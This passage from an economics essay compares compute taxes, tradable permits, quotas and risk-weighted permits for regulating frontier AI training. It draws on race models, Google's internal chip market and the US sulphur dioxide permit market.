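where σ² is now the variance of u. The tax is therefore better when β is larger than h. If marginal harm is constant and u is 2, the tax wins by 6, the gap between 63 and 57 found earlier for a better algorithm. If marginal harm rises at 1/4 per unit, the tax wins by only 1.5, and if it rises at 1 per unit, the cap wins by 12.

The regulator's uncertainty about the level of harm doesn't appear in the formula, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about private value. Developers don't respond to the level of harm or to the regulator's uncertainty about it, so a mistake about the level reduces welfare by the same amount under both instruments.

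A tax also avoids the loss from dividing the cap badly, so its advantage over imperfect quotas is larger by that amount. With u = 2 and constant marginal harm, its advantage over equal quotas is 6 + 9 = 15.

Equal quotas can still be worthwhile despite their inefficiency. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them would be inefficient, because a flight costs some airlines more than others, but it would be better than offering a price and getting too few flights. For the same reason, someone who believes that disaster becomes likely above some total amount of compute should prefer equal quotas to a tax. Kang extends this preference to regulators that could use any schedule of payments. Under Weitzman's kind of uncertainty, such a regulator should still control the quantity if it wants the best worst-case result.

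*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* (Williams 2002) compares tradable limits with fixed ones under the same kind of uncertainty. Fixed limits can do better when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes. In the running example, different developers' compute is perfectly substitutable because harm depends only on the total. If each developer's models posed a separate danger that grew with that developer's own compute, trading could move permits to the developers whose additional compute does the most harm.

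Companies may care less than economists about the choice between taxes and permits. *Comparison of Tax and Cap-and-Trade Carbon Pricing Schemes* (2025) shows that, in a model with random emissions, each company's expected wealth is the same under both policies if they are set to achieve the same expected emissions.

### Why a fixed cap loosens

All these instruments go out of date as algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 2.8 times a fixed cap today would fit under it a year later. Litowitz and colleagues cite a faster fall, about tenfold a year, in the price of running a model of given ability, but that figure is for inference rather than training and also reflects cheaper chips and thinner profit margins.

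In the running example, the developers would use 21 units of compute without a cap. Suppose the amount of useful work they want stays the same while each unit gradually does more. After about six and a half months, 12 units do the work that 21 did at the start, so the cap no longer restricts anyone. If harm depends on the work done, it has risen from 36 to 63, even though the developers have stayed within the cap throughout.

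To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to cut the cap by about 65% a year, and perhaps by much more later. In Gan's scenario, AI systems that do AI research make progress ten times as fast with the same compute by the end of the 18 months. Even a shrinking cap would miss some gains in capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that pre-training, which regulators first used as their measure, has lost relative importance. Developers now gain more from reinforcement learning, which comes later in training, and from extra compute when a model answers a question. A cap on all training compute covers reinforcement learning but not the compute used to answer questions. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, explains that as the cost of reproducing a capability falls, more actors find it worth acquiring. Many of them would be too small for the cap to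 cover.

The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure frontier capabilities, partly with private tests that companies can't prepare for, and to adjust the required shares of compute accordingly. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2025), a regulator would probably not find such updating easy.

Tightening the cap is easier with permits than with tailored quotas, because the regulator only has to issue fewer permits. If the regulator halves the cap from 12 to 6 and also halves each firm's quota, to 3.5, 2 and 0.5, total private value is 42.75. If the firms can trade permits under the same cap, firm C stops training and total private value is 44.25.

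Saved permits are a problem because a permit from last year would allow 2.8 times as much work this year as when the regulator issued it. Williams recommends letting firms save permits for pollutants that accumulate, but not for those that do their damage at once. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, found that in a simple model either a fixed price or a fixed quantity does better than a cap with saving and borrowing.

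### Price floors and ceilings

A regulator can make the cap respond to some of these changes without a new decision each time. With a *price floor*, it refuses to sell permits below a set price, or buys them back at that price. With a *price ceiling*, it sells extra permits to anyone who will pay a higher set price. Marc Roberts and Michael Spence analysed this kind of mixture in 1976. A floor and ceiling at the same price amount to a tax, and a scheme with neither is an ordinary cap, so the best mixture does at least as well as either a tax or an ordinary cap alone.

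The table compares a tax of 3, a cap of 12, and a cap of 12 with a floor of 2 and a ceiling of 4. In each row, every developer's marginal value is 2 higher or 2 lower than the regulator expected.

| What happens | Welfare: tax | Welfare: cap | Welfare: cap with floor and ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values rise, harm stays at 3 per unit | 63 | 57 | 61.5 |
| Values rise, harm is 10 per unit beyond the twelfth | 21 | 57 | 40.5 |
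| Values fall, harm stays at 3 per unit | 14.5 | 9 | 13.5 |

The mixture is never the best in any row, but it avoids the worst results in all of them.

Floors and ceilings don't suit AI equally well. When better algorithms let developers do more work under the same cap and the permit price falls, a floor correctly takes permits off the market, but it may not take off enough. If each unit of compute does twice the work, the developers in the example use 10.5 units without a floor and 8.25 with a floor of 3. Those 8.25 units do the work of 16.5. Holding the work to 12 would take a floor of 6, because each unit now does twice the harm. So the floor has to rise with algorithmic progress too.

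A price ceiling could lead the regulator to sell extra permits just as each one becomes more dangerous, because the permit price may jump when a breakthrough makes compute much more productive. A carbon regulator doesn't have this problem, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whatever the power station earns from it. An AI regulator could limit the number of extra permits or sell them only after testing the newest models. It could also have no ceiling and accept that permits will sometimes be very expensive.

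## When private value and social value differ

Trading permits produces the largest total private value that the cap allows. This also maximises welfare at that cap if external harm depends only on total compute. If harm also depends on who trains, a sale that benefits both parties can harm other people by more than the two parties gain.

A unit of compute probably does not do the same harm everywhere. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes training compute as a limited predictor of risk, partly because compute does not reflect how developers distribute their models or how people use them. One developer might guard its model closely while another publishes a model of the same size for anyone to modify.

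### Developers that do different amounts of harm

Suppose a unit of compute causes harm of 6 if A uses it, 3 if B does and none if C does. The average harm is still 3, as in the earlier calculations, but the ranking of the two methods reverses.

| Rule | A | B | C | Private value | Harm | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | 10 | 7 | 4 | 82.5 | 81 | 1.5 |
| Trading under a cap of 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 69 | 54 | 15 |
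| Equal quotas of 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 60 | 36 | 24 |

Trading moves three units from C, where they do no harm, to A, where they do the most harm. This raises private value by 9 and harm by 18. Changing the cap would not make trading better than the quotas, because 12 is still the best cap for trading. Equal quotas are the best possible division here only because I chose harms that exactly offset the differences in private value.

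For the general condition, let hᵢ be the harm that developer i does per unit. Trading moves each developer from its equal quota by dᵢ = (aᵢ − ā)/b units. Private value rises by Σ(aᵢ − ā)²/(2b), as before, and harm rises by Σhᵢdᵢ. The dᵢ add up to zero, so we can subtract the average harm h̄ from each hᵢ without changing that sum. Therefore

gain from trade = Σ(aᵢ − ā)²/(2b) − Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(aᵢ − ā)/b = n[Var(a) − 2Cov(a, h)]/(2b).

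Trading does better than equal quotas only if the variance of the developers' private values, as measured by the aᵢ, is more than twice their covariance with harm. In the example, the variance and the covariance are both 6, so equal quotas do better. The slope b affects the size of the difference in welfare but not which method does better.

The factor of two arises because a buyer's advantage shrinks as it buys. A's marginal value starts 6 above C's and the two are equal by the end of the trade, so A's average advantage is 3 per unit. The difference in harm stays at 6 per unit. Trading gives higher welfare than quotas if a developer whose first unit is worth 1 more tends to do less than 0.5 more harm per unit.

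The sign of the covariance depends on why some developers value compute more. If A has better algorithms, each of its operations does more useful work and probably more dangerous work too. If harm is proportional to aᵢ and averages 3 per unit, the three developers do harm of about 4.3, 3 and 1.7 per unit, and trading beats equal quotas by only 1.3 instead of 9. If A is ahead because careful engineering attracts customers, the covariance could be negative. With harms of 0, 3 and 6 per unit, trading gives welfare of 51 and equal quotas give 24. Nobody seems to have estimated this covariance for AI developers, and I would not trust anyone's guess at its size.

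Compute is a stand-in for danger, much like the proxies pollution regulators use when they can't measure emissions directly. *Pollution Markets with Imperfectly Observed Emissions* (Montero 2005) models a permit scheme like one in Santiago, Chile, which covered about 600 sources of airborne particles. The regulator there could inspect a boiler but couldn't see how many hours it ran, so it required permits for the most the boiler could emit.

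In Montero's model, permits never cost firms more than a uniform standard, but they can lead to more pollution. This can happen if the firms that produce the most also find it expensive to clean up, because they buy permits while small firms install pollution-control equipment. It can also happen if installing the equipment makes a firm produce less. In his numerical examples, permits raise welfare by 33% in a favourable case and lower it by 8% in an unfavourable one. The advantage of permits shrinks as firms become more alike.

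### Harm that grows faster than compute

Even if the developers are equally careful, harm may depend on how evenly they share the compute. A developer with 7 units can train a more capable model than any of three developers with 4 units each, and the most dangerous abilities may appear only in the most capable model.

To represent this, add a risk of rx²/2 for each developer that uses x units, on top of the harm of 3 per unit. Equal quotas of 4 have squares that sum to 48, and the trading outcome of 7, 4 and 1 has squares that sum to 66. Trading therefore adds 9r to harm, and the gain from trade becomes

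9 − 9r = 9(1 − r).

For any number of developers, the welfare gain from free trading is (b − r)Σdᵢ²/2. Free trading therefore reduces welfare when r exceeds the slope b (1 in the example), because the marginal harm from a developer's compute then rises faster than its marginal value falls.

A ban on trading would still go too far. At a given cap, the best division makes aᵢ − (b + r)xᵢ the same for every developer, which gives

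xᵢ = Q/n + (aᵢ − ā)/(b + r).

With r = 1.5, the developers should use 5.2, 4 and 2.8 units. A still buys from C, but 1.2 permits instead of 3. The gain over equal quotas is Σ(aᵢ − ā)²/(2(b + r)), which falls as r rises but never reaches zero.

| r | Best division (A, B, C) | Gain from free trading | Gain from limited trading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7, 4, 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 6, 4, 2 | 4.5 | 6 |
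| 1 | 5.5, 4, 2.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 5.2, 4, 2.8 | −4.5 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 4.75, 4, 3.25 | −18 | 2.25 |

A rule that let each developer buy or sell at most 1.2 permits would produce the r = 1.5 division exactly. Montero's hybrid policy is similar in that firms trade freely but none may fall below a minimum standard of cleanliness. In his model, the best hybrid is often permits alone and almost never standards alone.

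The threshold at r = 1 holds only if the cap is loose enough for all three developers to keep training. A regulator that knew r was 1.5 would not choose a cap of 12, since welfare there is negative however the compute is divided. Equal quotas do best at a total of 4.8 units, with welfare of 9.6. Free trading does best at a cap of 4.4, with welfare of about 11. C would sell all its permits at that cap, but it starts with so few that trading can't concentrate compute as much as under a looser cap. A tight cap therefore weakens the case against trading when the concern is large training runs.

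The same term can stand for concentration of power. The Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared market shares. It rises from 0.33 under equal quotas to 0.46 after free trading. Someone who would give up 9 of private value, about 13% of the total, to prevent that rise has an r of 1 and is indifferent between the two methods. Anyone who would give up more should want to limit trading.

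The value of r could also be negative. Each frontier developer is another place from which a dangerous model could escape or be stolen, so having fewer developers might be safer. Formal work on races between developers is relevant here.

### Races and customers taken from rivals

Part of what a developer gains from a better model is money that its rivals would otherwise have earned. That gain is part of the model's private value but not its social value.

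If the gap between private and social value per unit of compute is the same for every developer, it changes the best cap but gives no reason to prefer quotas. Suppose each unit of compute reduces rivals' profits by 2, whoever uses it, and causes other harm of 3. The total loss to others is then 5 per unit, and the best cap falls from 12 to 7. A regulator that compared the permit price of 3 at a cap of 12 with the harm of 3 alone would wrongly conclude that the cap was right.

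The choice between permits and quotas depends on whether the developers that spend the most on compute also gain the most at rivals' expense. If a share s of every aᵢ comes at rivals' expense, the covariance condition reduces to s < ½. The same threshold applied to developers that outbid others because they were rich.

Racing also affects how fast and how carefully developers work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical developers, each with a growing stock of compute. Each developer spends 5% of its compute on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between building more capable models and serving customers. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value, and finishing earlier improves its odds. A developer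 that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three when all three are level.

Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative risk before a developer will accept it. Let δ be the monthly discount rate, n the number of developers, π the prize's share of industry value and κ the strength of the link between speed and winning. Finishing a month earlier is worth δ to a developer because profits come sooner, plus κ(n − 1)π/n from better odds. But the developer counts only 1/n of the risk that its speed adds to the industry. Multiplying through by n gives the required reduction:

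nδ + κ(n − 1)π.

Developers bound by a common rule would require only δ, because someone wins the prize however fast they all go. With Gan's numbers, developers under the common rule require 0.25% a month, while a racing developer requires about 8.3%, of which 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

Racing developers go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed the rule that maximises their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. If the prize didn't depend on speed but they still ignored part of the risk, it would take 55 months, with a 12% chance.

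These figures should carry little weight as forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% are again the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan also chose κ to make racing developers spend half of their compute on research, so the strength of the contest is largely an assumption. The contest accounts for about 91% of the difference in risk if we remove it first, and 39% if we remove it after the other force. With a full-speed risk of 25%, the average over the two orders is 44%. The finding that each force makes the other worse looks much more reliable.

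A legal cap on training compute limits all developers at once, whether the government uses tradable permits or quotas. The developers in Gan's model can't set such a limit themselves. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it sets no limit on speed and, in Gan's model, does not slow the race. Even if every developer in the model had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%, because the developers would put all their remaining compute into research.

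Unlike quotas, tradable permits let a developer buy a lead. Gan's model has identical developers and no permit trading, so this argument is my own extension. Suppose there are three developers, A, B and C. If A buys permits from C to get ahead, the price should compensate C for its worse odds, because C can refuse to sell, but nobody compensates B. A and C can therefore agree on a sale that leaves the three developers worse off in total, even before counting harm to the public.

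### Fewer developers or more

Models of AI races suggest that spreading compute across many companies can make AI development more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides a limited supply of resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. With more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

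When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing to AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. As Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds*, a firm that drops out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are fewer firms than the critical number, they also make it safer, because a firm with resources to spare puts more into safety. Any cap on a three-firm industry could therefore leave each firm with less for safety. It's unclear whether the present industry is above or below the critical number. Capping only the training of more capable models would avoid some of this loss, since safety work would use compute outside the cap.

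Consolidation can improve welfare in some versions of the model, which favours trading. In the running example, C sells all its permits once the cap falls to 9, leaving two developers. The race Gan models is slower with two developers than with three, and the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan initially assumes that extra developers increase risk only by strengthening incentives to race. If every developer also adds a fixed amount of danger, its research share can fall as rivals enter, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five developers.

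Someone who worries mostly about accidents in a race may welcome the concentration that trading brings, while someone who worries about power in one company's hands will not. I don't think the formal work can settle this, because neither model includes any harm from the winner's power over everyone else.

The models also differ on what one cautious developer can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if one firm credibly commits to safety. In Gan's model, if one of n developers slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize is more than n(n − 2) times each developer's other stake, and speed up when it is less. With three developers and a prize three times the stake, the prize equals this threshold, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown. A larger one does make them slow down, but much less than a common rule would.

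Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead firms to release models too early when being first is very profitable, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. Competition can also lead too few firms to enter, because some may hold back to learn from rivals' experiments for free.

### Spillovers and neglected safety work

When other people benefit from a developer's work, the developer's willingness to pay understates the social value of its compute. The covariance condition still applies if we count a benefit to others as negative harm. Suppose each unit of compute causes harm of 3 whoever uses it, but C publishes its methods, and each unit it uses brings others a benefit of 3. Trading and equal quotas then both give welfare of 36. If the benefit is larger than 3, equal quotas give higher welfare, because the market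 gives C too little compute.

Spillovers can also strengthen the case for trading. If customers gain as much from every developer's models as the developer does, the social gain from trade is 18 instead of 9. The case for trading depends largely on whether low bidders have little to offer or give away much of the value they create.

Safety research is a spillover of particular concern because it protects people who don't pay for it. In the allocation paper discussed earlier, Gan asks whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from research on stronger models. The same amount of compute supports the same amount of safety work either way, but only taking it from research delays stronger models, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before they arrive.

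Where the compute for safety work should come from depends on how much of a developer's compute can serve customers once the race to build stronger models is over. If more than about 63.5% can, it should come from customers' share, because delaying the end of the race would deprive them of a great deal of service. Below that, some should come from research too. Moving compute from customers to safety early in the period reduces the services customers receive during the period by 11.5%, and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a more optimistic starting point.

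Gan finds that if research already uses more than about 64% of compute, taking compute from research reduces welfare less than taking it from customers, no matter how much customers can use. Anthropic may be above that threshold, since it spends at most 27% of its compute budget on paying customers. This is uncertain because some of the rest goes to free users.

A cap on training doesn't by itself create safety research. A developer that loses training compute can use the chips to serve paying customers instead, and its incentive to protect outsiders is as weak as before. If safety experiments also need permits, then at a price of 3 developers pay for them as though they were dangerous. Exempting them gives developers a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety experiments.

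The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, because most research is a mixture of both. It proposes making developers publish the results of research that uses exempt compute. A developer that used this compute to improve its models would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. A permit scheme could adopt the same condition. But developers might keep their best methods out of the published experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant to models that use those methods.

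### Risk-weighted permits

A regulator can account for unequal harm by selling permits for harm instead of compute. For each unit of compute, a developer must surrender a number of permits equal to the regulator's estimate of the harm from that unit. In the example, A must surrender 6 permits per unit, B 3 and C none, and the regulator issues 36 permits.

At a permit price of p, a developer with weight wᵢ trains until its marginal value equals wᵢp, so it uses aᵢ − wᵢp units. Permit demand is 6(10 − 6p) + 3(7 − 3p) = 81 − 45p, which equals 36 when p is 1. A, B and C then use 4 units each. This is the best division, with welfare of 24, and the regulator reached it without knowing any of the private values.

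If the government gives each developer 12 of these permits free, the careless developer, A, needs 24 and buys 12 from the careful developer, C, at a price of 1 each. The payment lowers A's private value from 32 to 20 and raises C's from 8 to 20.

Weights also reward safety work. Suppose A could cut its harm from 6 to 3 per unit by spending 10 on safeguards, and the regulator adjusts the number of permits to keep their price at 1. With a weight of 3, A would train 7 units, and its value after buying permits would rise from 8 to 24.5. A would therefore spend the 10, and welfare would rise by 6.5 after that cost. Under ordinary permits, A would gain nothing from the safeguards. Christoph's proposal centres on this incentive.

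The weights could also rise with a developer's own compute, to allow for the extra risk of large runs. With r = 1.5, if the weights matched the full harm and the government issued about 22 permits, the developers would use 2.8, 1.6 and 0.4 units. Welfare would be 13.2, compared with about 11 under free trading at its best cap. As under uniform quotas, developers would have a reason to split into several companies.

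Pollution research gives some support for weighting. Trading can move pollution to places where it does more damage, and Muller and Mendelsohn (2009), in *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, estimate that weighting sulphur dioxide trades by the damage from each source would have saved between $310 million and $940 million a year. They explain in a Cato Institute article that they used a computer model, covering 10,000 sources and six pollutants, to trace emissions through air quality and human exposure to their effects and the monetary value of those effects. This gave an exchange rate between any two sources.

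### What happens when the weights are wrong

Let εᵢ be the error in developer i's weight. If the permit price stays at 1 and every developer trains, its compute is wrong by εᵢ/b units, and

loss = Σεᵢ²/(2b).

Ordinary permits in effect give everyone a weight of 3. The errors are then −3, 0 and 3, and the formula gives the loss of 9 found above. A regulator that can see only a third of the true differences would set weights of 4, 3 and 2, which reduces the loss to 4, so weak information is worth using. But if the regulator confuses A with B, the loss is 9, the same as with ordinary permits.

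Permits can also lose welfare when the aᵢ differ from what was expected. Suppose every aᵢ turns out 2 higher. With correct weights and 36 permits, the price rises to 1.4, so A pays 8.4 per unit, although each unit causes harm of only 6. Welfare is 50.4, compared with 54 under taxes of 6, 3 and 0 per unit.

Fowlie and Muller (2013), in *Market-based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary Across Sources*, used data from a large American permit market and found that weighting trades by damage would have produced lower welfare than the unweighted trading the government used, because cutting emissions apparently cost more than expected. Weighted prices would have done better than weighted permits. Fraas and Lutter (2012), in *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, point out that in many cities, estimates of the damage from another ton of nitrogen oxides are negative because of the chemistry of the air,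 so trades based on them could increase emissions.

Economists who estimated the harm from air pollution had decades of data on air quality and health, but no one has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI. The AI Futures Project considers risk assessment the best long-run basis for regulation, but calls it subjective and expects companies to press assessors to find their models safe. It suggests averaging the estimates of several outside assessors with employee-level access to each company.

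The running example shows how strong the pressure would be. Suppose A persuades the assessors to lower its risk weight from 6 to 3 without becoming any safer. At a permit price of 1, it gains 16.5, as it would with real safeguards, but avoids their cost of 10. It then trains 7 units, harm to outsiders rises by 18 and welfare falls by 4.5. Unless evaluators can tell real safeguards from merely persuasive ones, risk weights make the persuasive ones more profitable.

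To set tailored quotas, a regulator would need to know both how much harm each developer does and what compute is worth to it. Permits weighted by harm require only the first, because trading spares the regulator from learning the second. But evaluators who know a developer's models and safeguards well enough to score them will also learn a lot about its business. This reduces the market's information advantage, and a regulator in that position could set decent tailored quotas.

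### The comparison with bank capital rules

Christoph accepts that a permit system would face measurement and evasion problems, but replies that bank regulators already manage similar ones. Banks must hold more capital against riskier assets, so they also gain from understating risk. He concludes that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all".

In the example with harms of 6, 3 and 0, he is right that imperfect pricing is better than no cap. Welfare is 1.5 with no cap and 15 with unweighted permits, which price compute very imperfectly. But equal quotas, which set no price, give 24. His argument therefore supports permits over doing nothing, but gives little reason to prefer them to quotas. Bad enough pricing can also be worse than no cap. If the weights are exactly backwards (0, 3 and 6) and the permit price is 1, A trains 10 units, C trains none and welfare is −2.

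The record of bank regulation is mixed as well. International rules let large banks use their own models to estimate risk. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets those rules, compared how 32 large banks rated the same borrowers. The differences could move some outlying banks' capital ratios by as much as two percentage points from a 10% benchmark. Regulators kept the risk weights, but banks must now also meet a leverage ratio that ignores them. In 2017 the committee also agreed to limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement.

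For compute permits, this suggests combining the weights with a fixed ceiling that no score can change. If no developer may use more than 5 units, A gains much less by talking its weight down to 3. It uses 5 units instead of 7, and the welfare loss is 0.5 instead of 4.5. The ceiling would reduce welfare if A actually became safer, since it would then block useful trades.

Banks also provide far better evidence for checking the scores, because borrowers default every year and regulators can compare a bank's predictions with what happened. A developer's score would mostly concern events that have never occurred, so evaluators would have to rely on lesser incidents and tests of dangerous abilities. I would trust such scores to separate a developer with almost no safeguards from one with good ones, but not to tell a weight of 4 from a weight of 5. A scheme with two or three broad classes would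 give developers less to argue about.

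## Evidence from markets that replaced fixed allocations

As far as anyone has reported, no government has capped total training compute, so no regulatory market in it has existed. Christoph's permits are only a proposal. The closest working example is inside Google, where a market has replaced fixed allocations for part of the company's AI training. Governments have also let power stations, factories and fishing boats trade limited rights, and economists have studied the results for decades.

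### Google's internal chip market

Google's business units have traditionally held fixed pools of chips. Every three or six months, planners estimate what each team needs and divide the pool accordingly. *Quota Marketplace*, a paper by the Google researchers who built the replacement, describes a market that covers several hundred thousand chips, a double-digit percentage of the company's AI chips. Thousands of employees use it every day.

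Each team receives an income of *credits*, which it can spend on any type of chip in any location. A business unit decides how many credits to issue to its teams, but Google's central administrators fix the unit's total purchasing power, called its *market weight*. If a unit with a weight of 100 issues 50 credits an hour, each credit is worth 2 in a common currency. If it issues 100, each is worth 1. A unit can therefore favour one of its teams over another, but it can't get more chips just by issuing more credits.

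The market clears about once a minute. Software adds up each team's waiting jobs and works out a bid, the number of credits the team will spend on a type of chip. It then finds the lowest price at which teams want no more chips than there are. Suppose 12 chips are available, and three teams each want 10 and bid 12, 8 and 4 credits. The price is 2 credits per chip, and the teams get 6, 4 and 2 chips. To keep prices steady, the software caps each team's bid at what it could keep paying for two hours.

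The researchers compared the market with a fixed pool of similar size, on the same popular type of chip. Jobs occupied 93% of the chips in the market pool and 75% in the fixed pool. Some of these jobs were *opportunistic*, meaning they ran on idle chips without an allocation, which the researchers liken to assigning chips at random. Opportunistic jobs occupied 5.67% of the market pool and 33.5% of the fixed pool, so jobs with an allocation occupied about 87% and 41.5%, respectively.

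The market also let Google use chips it had been holding in reserve. Production teams keep spare chips for surges in customer traffic, and they could lend these to the market because they could get them back within minutes. New chips that arrived before their owners were due to receive them also went into the market. Over ten weeks, these sources raised the market's capacity by at least about 25%.

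Teams responded to prices without instructions from management. When Google added new chips to a market pool and a fixed pool at the same time, use in the market pool kept pace with supply, while use in the fixed pool lagged well behind. One new type of chip started at a very low price because few teams had software that could run on it. Teams adapted their software, and its price soon rose almost to that of the older chip it could replace.

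### Rules that ignore value

*Quota Marketplace* also compares the market with *chip-hour* rules, which entitle each team to a certain amount of chip time and let the team choose when to request it. One such system, Karma, gives priority to the teams that have used the least so far. A compute quota that a developer could use at any time of year, or save for later, would work similarly. Under these rules, teams report how many chips they want but not how much they value them.

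The researchers prove that every rule of this kind can waste chips, even if a chip is only ever worth one of two amounts. Suppose teams X and Y share two chips today and two tomorrow, and both request every chip. A chip is worth 1 to X today and almost nothing tomorrow, while the reverse is true for Y. Their requests are identical, so the rule gives each team one chip a day, worth just over 1 in total to each team. If X had both chips today and Y had both tomorrow, each would get 2. The market achieves this because X spends all its credits today and Y saves its credits for tomorrow.

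Teams can also reduce welfare by hiding what they want. Suppose two chips are available each day. A chip today is worth 0.4 to X and nothing to Y, and a chip tomorrow is worth 1 to both. Under a rule like Karma's, X asks for nothing today, because it would gain 0.8 from using both chips but lose a chip worth 1 tomorrow. Today's chips sit idle, and each team gets a total value of 1. If the teams had equal credits and took prices as given, a chip today would cost 0.4 times as much as a chip tomorrow. X would buy both of today's chips, Y would get more of tomorrow's, and each team would get a total value of 1.4.

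Chip-hour rules can also be unfair to a team whose needs come all at once. If three teams share three chips for three days and one of them needs chips only on the first day, an equal split gives that team one usable chip-day out of nine. In the market, it spends all its credits on the first day and gets three. A developer in the middle of a large training run similarly needs many chips at once.

The proof that the market avoids such waste is much like Montgomery's. It too assumes that no team can move prices, and it adds the assumption that every team can predict its own needs and future prices. Both assumptions are reasonable for thousands of users inside Google, but much less so for three or four developers.

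The result is also weaker than Montgomery's, because it only rules out changes that would help one team without hurting another, so total value may still be below the maximum. Google's business units pay the company for their purchasing power, but the credits can be spent only on chips. If A, B and C had equal credits for a single period and a cap of 12, each would spend everything and get 4 units. Total private value would be 60, as under equal quotas, instead of 69. C would have no reason to sell to A because it would have no use for A's credits.

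To reach the best division with credits, the administrators would have to issue them in the ratio 7 to 4 to 1, which requires the same knowledge as setting tailored quotas. Google's market is therefore a better model for trading across time and chip types than for trading between companies that pay each other money.

### How far the Google results carry over

Google did not assign work to the two pools at random. The market suits exploratory work and jobs that can tolerate interruptions, so the pools may have run different kinds of jobs, which could explain some of the gap in occupancy. The gap in opportunistic use also partly follows from the definitions. The market revises allocations every minute to match teams' waiting jobs, so nearly every running job has an allocation and few count as opportunistic.

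High occupancy doesn't necessarily mean high value, because a busy chip may be running a useless experiment. High occupancy is also a worse goal for a regulator than for Google. If A, B and C each left a quarter of its quota of 4 unused, total private value would fall from 60 to 49.5, but external harm would fall by 9, so welfare would drop by only 1.5.

The results support the premise that users need training compute at different times and respond quickly to its price, and they show that software can run such a market on a very large scale. They can't show whether rival companies would trade, because one owner sets every team's budget and forbids teams to disrupt each other deliberately. The researchers note that because teams pay only for jobs that run, a hostile team could request an enormous job that is unlikely ever to start and raise the price for everyone else without paying anything.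 Developers would at least have to pay for the permits they bought to squeeze a rival.

Google's engineers also had trouble with small markets. They considered a separate market for each location, but found that prices would be volatile because each market would have too few chips and users. They merged the locations into one market for each type of chip, and accepted that in about 10% of cases a team would have enough allocation but the chips it needed would be in the wrong place. A regulator with four frontier developers could not do the same, because it would have no other markets to merge.

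### Sulphur dioxide permits

The American sulphur dioxide market is a better test of trading between companies. Congress created it in 1990 to cut power stations' emissions to about half their 1980 level. Each generating unit receives free permits based on the fuel it burned in 1985–87, and its owner can use, sell or save them. The market covered the 110 dirtiest power stations from 1995 and all but the smallest fossil-fuel stations from 2000.

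Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, used data from 1985 to 1994 to estimate each generating unit's cost of cutting emissions further by switching to lower-sulphur coal. They then compared the lowest cost of meeting the overall limit with the cost of a uniform standard, which would set the same maximum emissions per unit of fuel for every power station. The table gives their results in millions of 1995 dollars.

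| Year | Uniform standard | Perfect trading | Actual cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 802 | 552 | 832 |
| 1996 | 777 | 571 | 910 |
| 2010 (forecast) | 1,820 | 1,040 | – |

The forecast saving of about $780 million a year is 43% of the cost of the uniform standard. But in the first two years, companies spent more than they would have under that standard. The difference in 1995 was small, and if an industry survey's estimate of $728 million for that year's actual cost is right, companies spent less than they would have under the standard. Both estimates of the 1995 cost are far above the cost of perfect trading.

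Carlson and colleagues partly blame other government policies for the imperfect trading of sulphur permits. To protect miners of high-sulphur coal, some state regulators gave companies advance approval to recover the cost of scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, but left it unclear whether companies could recover the cost of other methods. Congress also gave bonus permits to companies that installed scrubbers. The companies were also new to permit trading. Even so, the market price of a permit was close to what perfect trading would have produced. A permit price close to that level is therefore weak evidence that compute has reached the developers that value it most.

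Much of the savings that officials credited to trading came from cheaper low-sulphur coal and better ways of burning it, which would have lowered costs under a uniform standard too. Cheaper transport also made distant power stations' costs more alike, which reduced the gain from trade, consistent with the loss formula for equal quotas. The gain from trading compute permits could shrink for the same reason if leading developers' methods spread quickly to their rivals.

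Forcing companies to install scrubbers would have cost $2.6 billion a year, so switching from mandatory scrubbers to a uniform standard saves about as much as switching from a uniform standard to perfect trading. A compute quota is already as flexible as a uniform standard, because each developer decides how to use its allowance. Estimates of how much permit markets save over mandatory technology therefore exaggerate what trading would add to compute quotas.

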